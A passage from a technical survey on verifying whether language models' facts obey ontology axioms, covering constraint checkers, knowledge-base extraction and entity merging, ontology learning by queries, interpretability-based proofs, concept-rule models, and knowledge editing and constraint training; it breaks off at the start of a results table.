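SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for constraints on graphs of triples. A SHACL shape selects some nodes, such as all countries, and sets conditions for them, such as having at most one incoming capitalOf link. A validator checks each node and lists every failure, so one error does not affect the rest. It treats missing triples as false and different identifiers as different things. However, it uses any subclass links in the data to determine a node's classes. If a user loads "Capital is a subclass of City" along with the triples, every capital counts as a city, so the check of that axiom can't fail.

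A graph model checker tests whether a logical formula holds on a graph. Louie, Palanques-Tost and colleagues (2026), in *Specification, Verification, and Synthesis over Heterogeneous Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, define a logic for this purpose and apply it to a graph of 1,723 genes, diseases and biological pathways. A formula can require that at least one neighbour, every neighbour or every node in the graph has a given property. Each node has exactly one type, so if City and Country were types, the axiom that nothing is both would hold automatically. Storing them as yes/no attributes, as the graph does for whether a drug acts on a gene, would allow the checker to test the axiom. The logic has no operator for counting neighbours, so it cannot directly express the rule that each country has at most one capital.

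The same data can therefore lead to different verdicts:

| In the database | Reasoner | SHACL validator | Graph model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is a capital, with no entry as a city. | Infers that it is a city | Error | Error |
| Chad has no capital, although the ontology requires one. | Infers a nameless capital | Error | Error |
| France has two capitals, "Paris" and "City of Paris". | Infers that they are the same | Error | No operator for this axiom |
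| Paris is both a city and a country. | Contradiction | Error | Error |

### Contradictions created by merging

Suppose a database states that Paris is the capital of France and a son of King Priam of Troy, and the ontology states that no city is a person. A reasoner finds a contradiction, but the language model may have correctly described a city and a Trojan prince, which the program then merged because they share a name. Hu and colleagues found this error when they extracted facts about ancient Babylon with a version of their method that identifies entities by name alone.

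Under the open-world reading, merging names can create a contradiction but never remove one, because any interpretation that satisfies the facts after a merge also satisfies the original facts, with both names standing for the same element. If "Paris" and "City of Paris" remain separate, a reasoner will miss a conflict between a fact about one and a fact about the other.

Duplicates can instead create errors when a validator treats every identifier as a different thing. The Eurozone has 21 members, but the database that relied on names listed 365, presumably because many countries appeared under several names. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30.

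Merging relations can also cause contradictions. Ghosh and colleagues found that the program had merged "founder" with "founder of", which reverses the direction of some facts. If it did the same with "capital" and "capital of", the triple "France, capital, Paris" would become capitalOf(france, paris). The third axiom of the capital ontology would then make France a capital, the first would make it a city, and the second would prevent it from being a country.

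GPTKB 2.0 reduces these errors by giving each entity an identifier and a short description, so the database can contain two entities called Paris. When a name appears in a new triple, the program gives a language model the triple and the five existing entities with the most similar names. The model selects one of them, classifies the entity as new, or marks the match as uncertain. For example, "Munich" in a list of an actor's notable works refers to the film, not the city. The program also includes the description when it prompts for more facts, so that the answers concern the right entity.

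Hu and colleagues manually checked 100 merges of each kind and found that 98% were correct when the names were the same and 91% when they differed. For classes, 87% were correct, and a wrongly merged class can affect every entity in it.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone extract a database on a chosen topic from a chosen language model. The tool merges entries that appear to refer to the same thing. One of the researchers checked 61 merges without knowing which settings had produced them, and estimated that 78% were correct (95% confidence interval 66% to 89%). Most errors merged related but distinct things. In a German run, for example, the tool merged "Sonnengott", which means "sun god", into Shamash, a particular sun god.

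When 22% of merges are wrong, the share of contradictions that are spurious could be much higher than 22%, because a wrong merge is more likely to produce a contradiction than a correct one. Suppose that 30% of wrong merges lead to a contradiction, and that 2% of correct merges do because the language model's own facts conflict. Out of 1,000 merges, the 220 wrong ones then produce 66 contradictions and the 780 correct ones about 16, so merging errors cause about 80% of the contradictions. If 98% of merges were correct, the same assumptions would give 6 spurious contradictions out of about 26. The 30% and 2% rates are invented, and the real ones depend on the ontology, since merging two gods, for instance, may not violate any axiom.

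A merging error may come from a different language model than the one under test. GPTKB 2.0 took its facts from GPT-5.1 but used the cheaper GPT-5-mini to decide on merges. In most runs of the Studio evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B supplied the facts and Qwen3.8-27B decided on merges.

Users of the Studio can choose a setting that considers a merge only when two names are very similar. This raised the accuracy of merges from 73% to 87%, but it left more duplicates, and the database on Babylon grew from 662 entities to 1,104. With this setting, a reasoner would report fewer false contradictions but miss more real ones.

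A tester can also trace each contradiction back to its sources. The website presented in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) shows the triple and the candidates behind each merge. If the merge was wrong, the tester can separate the entities and check again. If it was right, the tester can ask the language model about each fact again, with the entity's description in the question. The description can change a triple's apparent meaning. When Hu and colleagues withheld the descriptions from the automated judge, the share of triples it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%.

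### Violations that extraction misses

A contradiction between two facts shows up only if the language model produces both. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest group of similar runs, each of the 52 answers contained about 21 triples, but together they contained 79 different ones. The average triple therefore appeared in only 14 of the 52 runs (27%), although some triples were paraphrases of each other. The program normally queries each entity once, and two independent facts that each appear in 27% of runs have only a 7% chance of appearing in the same run.

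The form of the question hides other violations. The program prompts only for facts, not denials, so if a language model would answer "no" to "Is Canberra a city?", the database may not record that answer. The model also lists all its facts about an entity in one answer, which may hide conflicts that separate questions would reveal.

The number of facts extracted also depends on the language of the prompt. Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when asked in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Giordano and colleagues call the extracted facts a lower bound on what a language model holds. That is true of the number of facts, but the model might not repeat some of the triples in the database.

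### What a verdict on the database says about the network

If the database passes, the triples this language model produced for these prompts, once merged and translated into the ontology's vocabulary, contain no violation. The result does not cover facts that the extraction missed or other prompts.

If the database violates an axiom, the violation counts against the network only when every merge behind it is correct and the language model confirms each fact in a separate question. If the violation is a missing entry, the tester has to ask the model for the missing fact, and only a denial counts against the network. A violation confirmed this way disproves the claim that the network's answers obey the axiom, even if the rest of the database is incomplete.

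A database of 100 million triples can have too many contradictions to trace by hand, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many are genuine. Suppose a reasoner reports 10,000 contradictions, and a tester examines a random 200 of them and confirms 60. At 95% confidence, between 24% and 37% of the reported contradictions are genuine, or at least about 2,400. The network may contain others that the extraction missed.

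*Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes building databases of this kind to study language models. According to Giordano and colleagues, the proposal is that developers should eventually publish one with each model, as they now publish model cards, which document a model's intended uses and limits. Outsiders could then test their own ontologies on a closed model without paying for millions of prompts. But a developer could choose favourable prompts or delete embarrassing triples, so outsiders would still have to put a sample of the questions to the model themselves.

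### Learning an ontology from a network's answers

One can also try to extract general axioms directly. In a framework known as exact learning, a learner tries to identify an unknown target ontology by questioning a teacher. Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies*, had a human expert in mind as the teacher, but a trained network can play the same role. The learner knows the names of the classes and relations and can ask two kinds of question:

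- A membership query asks whether a given axiom, such as Capital ⊑ City, follows from the target.
- An equivalence query presents a whole draft ontology and asks whether it is equivalent to the target. If it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is an axiom that follows from one of the two but not from the other.

If every axiom has the form A ⊑ B with two class names, membership queries are enough, because n classes allow fewer than n² such axioms. Once axioms can combine classes, the number of queries can grow exponentially. Ozaki proves this with a construction in which n features have two options each, and a secret axiom states that everything with one particular combination of options belongs to class M. Each membership query about a combination rules out only that combination, so with 30 features the learner may need more than a billion queries. If the learner's draft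 lacks only the secret axiom, one equivalence query is enough, because the teacher has to reveal the combination as a counterexample.

The results of Konev and colleagues and of Ozaki show that much depends on the form of the axioms. Here, "polynomial" means polynomial in the combined size of the target and the largest counterexample.

| Description logic | An axiom it allows | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
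| DL-Lite without nested expressions | Capital ⊑ ∃locatedIn.⊤ | In polynomial time, even with only one kind of query |
| DL-Lite with nested expressions on the right | Capital ⊑ ∃locatedIn.∃borders.Country | With polynomially many queries, but Konev and colleagues leave polynomial time open |
| EL with only class names on the right | City ⊓ ∃capitalOf.Country ⊑ Capital | In polynomial time, with both kinds of query |
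| EL with only class names on the left | Capital ⊑ ∃locatedIn.Country | In polynomial time, with both kinds of query |
| Full EL | ∃capitalOf.Country ⊑ ∃locatedIn.Country | Not even with polynomially many queries |

A language model can answer membership queries, but it cannot reliably compare a draft of a thousand axioms with all the answers it would give. The learner therefore replaces each equivalence query with a random sample of axioms. It queries the model about each one and compares the answer with the draft. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the draft.

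The result is probably approximately correct (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ, the final ontology disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of the axioms drawn from the same distribution. To see why, suppose a draft's error is greater than ε. The chance that it agrees with the network on m independent samples is then below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner may test many drafts, so it allows a failure probability of δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, which add up to less than δ. The test of draft number i then needs

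m ≥ (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2) / ε

samples. With ε = δ = 0.05, that is 74 for the first draft and 199 for the tenth.

This guarantee can be almost useless if the learner draws axioms from the wrong distribution. With 100 class names, there are 9,900 possible inclusions between two different classes. If the network accepts 100 of them, an ontology with no axioms differs from it on only about 1% of uniformly drawn inclusions, well within a 5% error limit. The sample therefore has to contain a substantial share of axioms that the network accepts.

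Exact learning also assumes that the teacher's answers fit some ontology in the chosen language, which may not be true when the teacher is a network. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* for Horn rules, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. Their membership queries describe an individual rather than an axiom. Suppose a network accepts a city that is only a port and a city that is only a capital, but rejects a city that is neither. Its answers follow the rule that every city is a port or a capital. Horn rules can't express this, because any set of them that allows the first two cities also allows a city with only the features they share.

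The standard learning algorithm may never stop when it queries such a network. Blum and colleagues' version always stops, though it can take exponential time. With true equivalence queries, it finds the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for the network, called its Horn envelope, and with random samples it finds an approximation. In tests on language models based on BERT, an early transformer, the extracted rules revealed gender biases about occupations.

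In *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*, Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (2024) put membership queries to five language models, using small ontologies about animals, cells, football, families and universities. Llama 2 (7B) accepted the most axioms, 64 of 67, and GPT-3.5 accepted 57. A language model that always answers "true" would have accepted all 67, so the researchers also asked about every possible inclusion between two class names. Only 18% to 24% of the inclusions that Llama 2 (7B) accepted followed from the ontology in question, and on two of the ontologies it seems to have accepted everything. The highest share for any language model on any ontology was 71%. Some of the accepted inclusions that did not follow from the ontologies may be true but missing from them.

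Magnini and colleagues also looked for axioms that a language model did not accept even though they followed from others it had accepted, and found only 11 among 530 answers. A language model that accepts nearly everything would also do well on this test. All five language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. A later trial, *Actively Learning ℰℒ Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025), adds equivalence queries, which it simulates with a sample of labelled inclusions.

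An ontology learned by asking a network about axioms contains only general statements that the network classifies as true. A tester can extract a database of individual facts from the same network and look for any that violate these axioms.

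## Can analysis of a network's internals support a proof about its facts?

Testing a network's answers cannot rule out constraint violations on untested questions, and general solvers do not yet scale to large language models. If researchers knew how a network recalls that Paris is a capital, they could build a proof around that mechanism and would only have to bound the effect of the rest of the network.

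### How transformers recall facts

In 2021, Geva and colleagues described the feedforward layers of transformers as key-value memories. Leaving out constants, such a layer turns its input x into

Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ,

where the key kᵢ is a row of the first weight matrix and the value vᵢ is a column of the second. When x points in much the same direction as a key, the layer adds a large multiple of the matching value to the activations.

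A year later, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that matter most for recalling a fact. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the network no longer produced the answer. In further noisy runs, they restored activations from the normal run and measured how much the answer's probability recovered. The results pointed to feedforward layers in the middle of the network. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) applied the method to spoken questions and found a similar but weaker pattern.

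*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* summarises a three-step account from later research. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name, such as "Angela Merkel", at its last token. Feedforward layers then add what the network has stored about her. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the requested attribute.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) acknowledges that simple pictures of the middle step are idealised, because networks represent far more features than they have neurons. They spread each feature over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

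### How many layers one fact needs

The researchers who gave the three-step summary also tested how much its middle step depends on particular layers. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce "German" and from which no layer could be dropped. In the layers outside the set, they replaced the activations for "Angela Merkel" with those for "Bill Gates". If the network still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

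| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of layers needed | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Facts for which the network could skip a layer along the way | 33% | 79% |
| Facts for which a different set of layers also worked | 80% | 83% |
| Average number of layers in the alternative set | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The networks usually finished processing the name early, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. This agrees with the older finding that the processing happens in a limited part of the network, but not with the idea that one layer holds the fact. It is unclear whether the networks use the alternative layers in normal operation or only when an experimenter blocks the usual route.

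Even if one layer promotes "city" for Canberra, other layers may promote something else more strongly, and a proof must rule that out.

### A memory with provable recall

The key-value idea does support a complete proof in a simpler device, the linear associative memory. Suppose it stores a list of facts. Fact i has a key kᵢ, which is a vector for a question such as "type of Paris", and a value vᵢ, which is a vector for the answer, such as City. All keys have length 1. The vectors for different answers also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. One matrix stores the whole list:

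W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

To look up fact j, the memory computes Wkⱼ, scores each answer by the dot product of its vector with the result, and returns the answer with the highest score. Each answer's score is then the sum of kᵢ · kⱼ over all stored facts i that have this answer.

Suppose that the dot product of two different keys always lies between −ε and ε, and that at most m keys share an answer.

- The right answer gets 1 from the fact's own key. At most m − 1 other keys share the answer, and each can take away at most ε, so the score is at least 1 − (m − 1)ε.
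- A wrong answer gets at most ε from each of at most m keys, so its score is at most mε.

The right answer therefore scores higher than any other answer by at least 1 − (2m − 1)ε. If (2m − 1)ε is below 1, the memory recalls every stored fact correctly.

With ε = 0.1 and m = 4, the lead is at least 0.3. With m = 6, the formula gives −0.1, so it no longer guarantees correct recall, and recall can fail. For example, suppose the memory stores the types of six cities and six countries. If Canberra's key has a dot product of −0.1 with each other city's key and 0.1 with each country's key, City scores 0.5 and Country scores 0.6, so the memory returns Country as Canberra's type.

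Suppose the list gives the type City to every place it records as a capital. Because the memory recalls every stored fact correctly, it returns City as the type of each of those capitals. A program can check that the list satisfies the axiom, and the proof of correct recall then shows that the memory satisfies it for every place on the list. The proof does not cover places outside the list, for which the memory still returns some answer.

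Type facts make the condition hard to meet because all cities share one answer. For 200 capitals, m is at least 200, so ε must be below 1/399, or about 0.0025. If the cities' keys never have negative dot products with each other, they can't lower each other's scores, and mε < 1 is enough. ε can then be almost 0.005.

For the stored keys alone, one could simply run the memory on each of them. The advantage of a proven lead is that it also covers inputs and weights that are slightly off:

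- If the input differs from kⱼ by a vector of length at most r, the lead shrinks by at most 2mr. With ε = 0.1 and m = 4, recall stays correct for every r below 0.0375, which covers infinitely many inputs around each key.
- If training produces W + E instead of W, the lead shrinks by at most √2 times the norm of E, which is the most that E can stretch a vector of length 1. In the same example, the norm can be as high as 0.21.

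A trained matrix could thus be verified by explaining most of it as a list of facts and bounding the remainder.

Feedforward layers can store more. According to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), a linear memory with d dimensions can store roughly d² associations, while the capacity of a feedforward layer grows almost in proportion to its number of weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a layer that provably returns any part of a stored triple when given the other two. For example, given the relation "capital of" and either Paris or France, it could return the other. But this layer uses three hidden units for every possible pair of subject and answer, or 120,000 units for 200 capitals and 200 countries.

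### What a real transformer adds

The proof above assumes that we know the keys, the values and the list, but a trained transformer comes with none of them. The vector that reaches a feedforward layer for "Paris" also depends on the rest of the prompt, so a single fact has many keys. The vectors for different answers are not all perpendicular, since there are usually more tokens than dimensions.

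Other parts of the network also change the scores. If together they can move each score by up to c in either direction, the proof holds only if the lead exceeds 2c. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the proof fails if they can move each score by 0.15, and a transformer has dozens of layers that add to the same activations.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer needs substantial changes to work with a purpose-built memory. The researchers made the transformer and the memory use the same embeddings, removed the residual connections (which carry activations past a layer unchanged), froze a normalisation step and fixed two of the attention layer's matrices. With these changes, the transformer took its answers from the memory more than 99% of the time on an artificial recall task.

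Large language models show signs of the interference that limits the linear memory. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall quality rises along an S-shaped curve with a network's size and with how often a topic occurs in the training data. The paper derives this curve from the idea that stored facts interfere with each other, and the curve accounts for 60% of the variation across 16 models. This result is consistent with interference, but it can't prove that a model has stored any particular fact correctly.

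### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof about a transformer therefore needs an explanation of what the important parts do and a bound on the effect of the rest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on a task simple enough to understand in detail. They trained transformers with one attention layer, one attention head and no feedforward layers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

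They trained 151 of these networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and wrote 102 proof strategies. Each strategy consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from the weights and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with the same design.

The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The more of this explanation a proof uses, the less computation it needs:

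| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and derive the rest | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst about it | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simple approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

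The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose y lies between 0 and 10, and one part of a network contributes −y to a score while another contributes y, so the total is always 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, whereas combining the terms that depend on y first gives 0. Leaving out a trick of this kind lowered the figure in the third row of the table from 70.2% to 34.9%.

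This technique works only where someone knows how the parts depend on each other. Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is unexplained remainders that look like noise. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and that product is almost entirely one simple pattern, so its remainder is small. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately must assume that all the remainders combine in the worst possible way. In slides from the Topos Institute (2024), one measure of the error is about 1.8 when computed exactly and about 97 when bounded step by step.

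Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to derive such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. If layer l can stretch differences by a factor Kₗ and the description of that layer adds an error τₗ, the total error after the layer is at most

eₗ = Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

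With K = 2 and τ = 0.01 in each of 32 layers, the bound is about 43 million. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single feedforward layer but none for the whole network.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the proof approach to a feedforward layer in other small networks, which add numbers on a clock face. They found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds these areas to approximate an integral.

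One response to the noise is to estimate a network's average behaviour instead of its worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this by passing an approximate probability distribution through the network's layers. For wide networks with random weights, this was more accurate than running the network on random inputs. The result is still an estimate, so it can't rule out a violation. Trained networks are also harder to analyse, and nobody has yet fully explained the ones in *AlgZoo*, the Center's collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

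Proofs about facts are also hard to keep short. The short rule "output the largest number" covers 16.8 million inputs, but no short rule gives the capitals of 200 countries, so a proof that a network recalls them all can hardly be much shorter than the list. An axiom might be easier to prove than the facts it governs. If a network added a "city" direction whenever it added a "capital" direction, one inequality could cover every capital. Nobody has shown that a language model stores the axiom Capital ⊑ City in this way.

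Even a successful proof of this type can have exceptions. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. A proof of this type for an axiom would resemble a statistical certificate, but without the sampling error.

### Circuits with guarantees

An explanation is often a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers hold the rest of the network at fixed values, such as zero, and compare the output with that of the full network on sample inputs.

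Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace testing on samples with a proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use the solver α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a set amount everywhere in a small region around the sample images. To find the circuit, they start with the full network and remove one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

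| Images | Components, sampling | Circuits that hold throughout the region, sampling | Components, with proof | Time per circuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

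Most of the circuits found by sampling stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image. The proven circuits always match, by construction, and are only slightly larger. However, the networks are small vision models, and the circuits explain how a network classifies near-copies of particular images.

A proven circuit can still contain useless parts. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a search that removes one at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if the circuit must also match the network for all values that components outside the circuit can take, under a technical condition on those values.

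For language models, similar checks have undermined some published explanations. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 as detecting when a name occurs twice. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested both on 60 sentences. With unchanged inputs, one head behaved as described in all 60 sentences and the other in 36. When the input vectors could vary by up to 0.0005, the first head's behaviour could still be proved for all 60 sentences, but the pair's behaviour could be proved for only one.

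Many explanations describe a sparse autoencoder rather than the language model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, each with a readable label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example in which slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen culture switches the active features to "workplace culture". Replacing one word with a synonym in prompts to GPT-2 left only about 11 of the 20 strongest features the same.

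The same paper proves upper bounds on how much such an autoencoder can differ from the layer it describes. Training the autoencoder to tighten these bounds reduced them by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when words were replaced with synonyms. This is partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to such changes: its predicted next word changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. The proofs also treat each layer separately. Chaining them together requires the region covered by each layer's proof to contain everything the previous layer can output, and at one layer the region was about five times too small.

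### Networks with readable rules

Researchers can build a network whose reasoning is readable from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. Concept-based models first predict concepts, which are properties that people can name, and then derive the final answer from them. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model, H-CMR, which also learns logical rules that derive some concepts from others.

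In H-CMR, a neural encoder predicts a few source concepts from the input. A memory holds several learned rules for every other concept. For each input, a neural selector assigns a weight to each rule, and the network applies the rules to the concepts it has already predicted. On four image datasets, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as ordinary neural networks.

Suppose H-CMR had learned these rules about places:

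- Capital ← City ∧ Parliament
- Capital ← City ∧ Embassies

Both rules require City, so whichever rule the selector picks, the network can't classify a place as a capital without also classifying it as a city. Capital ⊑ City therefore holds for every possible input. If the memory also contained the rule Capital ← Parliament, the network could classify a place like Ontario, which has a parliament but is not a city, as a capital.

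Debot and colleagues explain how a model checker can find constraint violations automatically. The user translates the rules into a propositional formula, adding one variable per rule to represent whether the selector has chosen it. Exactly one of these variables is true for each concept. The checker then looks for truth values that violate the constraint. One of their example constraints is that whenever the network predicts black wings, it must not predict white wings or a pigeon. Because the formula lets the selector choose any rule, the checker may report a violation that the real selector never produces, but it won't miss one that the selector does produce.

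The size of the encoder doesn't affect this check, so the check can succeed where solvers that work through every weight fail. However, it doesn't verify the source concepts, so it can prove that the labels are consistent with each other but not that they are correct. If the encoder mistakes an airport for a city, for example, the rules may classify the airport as a capital, and Capital ⊑ City still holds. The rules are also propositional, so they can't express axioms about relations, such as the limit of one capital per country.

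### Does the explanation need its own proof?

A specification for a trained network lacks anything inside the network for an axiom to refer to. Interpretability seems to provide this, for example by identifying a feature that is active for cities.

The objection is that nobody has proved the explanation correct. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that there is no precise definition of a valid interpretation. Labels for features usually come from another language model, which summarises the inputs that activate each feature. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites two reasons to be cautious about these labels. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights score about as well on label quality as those trained on real networks, and two autoencoders trained on the same network and data learn different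 features.

The objection has little force when the explanation only guides the search for a proof. The proof that the counter growing by 2 never shows 7 includes a check that the counter is always even, so it doesn't matter where that idea came from. Likewise, the bounds of Gross and colleagues hold for any network of the given design, so a wrong explanation produces a weak bound rather than a false one.

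This also makes proofs a test of explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved bounds for a large share of its networks. Many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out to work differently from the explanation.

The objection is much stronger when the axiom's meaning depends on the explanation. A solver might prove that every input which activates feature 812 also activates feature 97. That proof would not establish that the features stand for capitals and cities, which is the embedding gap again. Someone has to check this by comparing the features with labelled places, which is a test on examples. A set of features may also be incomplete. If no feature represents embassies, no axiom about embassies can be stated, however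 accurate the other features are.

It is therefore safer to state the axiom using the network's questions and answers, which people already understand, and to use internal features only in the intermediate steps of the proof. A mislabelled feature might then make the proof fail, but it could not change the meaning of the axiom being proved.

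## What can be done when a model violates an axiom?

Suppose a check finds that a network classifies Paris as both a city and a country, and someone who knows the domain has confirmed that the axiom ruling this out is right. Developers can then respond in four ways, which offer different guarantees.

| Response | What changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the facts in the weights | The network | Nothing until someone checks the edited network |
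| Train with a penalty for violations | The network | Nothing until someone checks the trained network |
| Build the axiom into the network | The output layer, or every weight | The axiom holds for every input the construction covers |
| Check the answers | Only what users see | No answer that passes contradicts the ontology, if the checker translates it correctly |

### Editing facts in the weights

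Mousavi and Termehchy compare repairing a language model to repairing a database, where a program finds the rows that violate a constraint and changes them. They propose two versions for language models. Fact-based repair samples facts that the constraint governs, prompts the model about each, and edits the weights behind any answer that violates the constraint. Constraint-based repair would edit the weights that represent the rule itself, if the network stores such rules. This could take far fewer edits when an axiom covers thousands of places, but they report no experiments with either version.

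A single violation usually has several possible repairs. Suppose an axiom states that nothing is both a city and a country, and the network stores only City(paris) and Country(paris). Deleting either fact removes the contradiction, and the axiom doesn't determine which to delete. With 20 such places, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of deletions, or about a million.

Database researchers often choose the repair that changes the least. Suppose the network also stores Capital(paris) and capitalOf(paris, france). Each of these implies that Paris is a city, so a repair must delete either Country(paris) or the other three facts. Both repairs are minimal, in that undoing any one deletion brings the contradiction back, but the first changes less and is also correct. Suppose instead that a network correctly stores that Chad is a country, but also stores three false facts, that it is a city, a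 capital and the capital of Niger. The smallest repair then deletes the only true fact. Choosing correctly requires reference data or a person who knows the answer.

A network also has no rows to delete. Editing methods such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) instead replace the object of a triple by changing a feedforward layer. For a linear associative memory W and one of its keys k, the simplest edit of this kind is

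W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ.

The new matrix returns exactly v* for the key k. For any other key q, the output shifts by (k · q)(v* − Wk). The edit therefore affects other facts according to how much their keys overlap with k, regardless of what the ontology implies about them.

Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. A model edited to reflect this move should also classify Gitega as a capital and a city, and stop classifying Bujumbura as a capital. But it should still classify Bujumbura as a city in Burundi. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) distinguishes positive ripple effects, where related facts should change with the edit, from negative ones, where the edit disturbs facts that should stay the same. Its method checks the planned changes first and makes no edit if they fail the check.

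Recent but limited evidence suggests that editing a fact often fails to change the facts that follow from it. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and scores on facts that rules derive from them. With ROME on GPT-2 medium, most of the direct edits failed too. The F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the expected answer, was 16.4 out of 100 for the edited facts and 8.7 for the derived ones.

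Some of the rules are also only tendencies. In one example, changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian is supposed to change her husband's too, because spouses usually share a citizenship. Since they don't always, a network that leaves him British has not made a logical error.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Among successful edits, accuracy on logically implied facts was 33% for one model and 50% for the other, but there were only nine and eight such edits, respectively. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for long sequences of edits, includes a test of whether a language model can answer questions that combine several edited facts, according to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026). A language model could do well on that test and still violate an axiom about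 a place whose facts were not edited.

### Training on the axiom

Developers can also train the network on the rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a penalty based on the weighted model count, the same probability of satisfaction that ModelLog uses. If a network gives a place probability a of being a capital and b of being a city, the loss for "if it is a capital, it is a city" is

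L = −ln(1 − a(1 − b)).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the loss is 0.31. Training shifts the weights to reduce this number.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied the method to BeliefBank, a set of simple facts and rules such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal". They trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights, on facts about seven things and tested it on 12,636 facts about 85 others. When the model accepted a rule's premise, it also accepted the conclusion 83% of the time before training and 99% afterwards. ConCoRD, which uses a solver to correct the model's answers without changing its weights, reached 91%. Ordinary training on the same facts reached 72%, and the model then answered "false" to nearly everything because about 90% of the facts were false.

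Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the improvement carried over to new things because these resembled the things in training. To test transfer between classes, they trained Llama 2 (7B) on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower classes. Consistency with the rules rose from 41% to 80%.

Training on one kind of constraint can damage another, as their BeliefBank results for Llama 2 (7B) show:

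| Training | Factual accuracy (F1) | Accepts the conclusion after accepting the premise | Gives opposite answers to a statement and its denial | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
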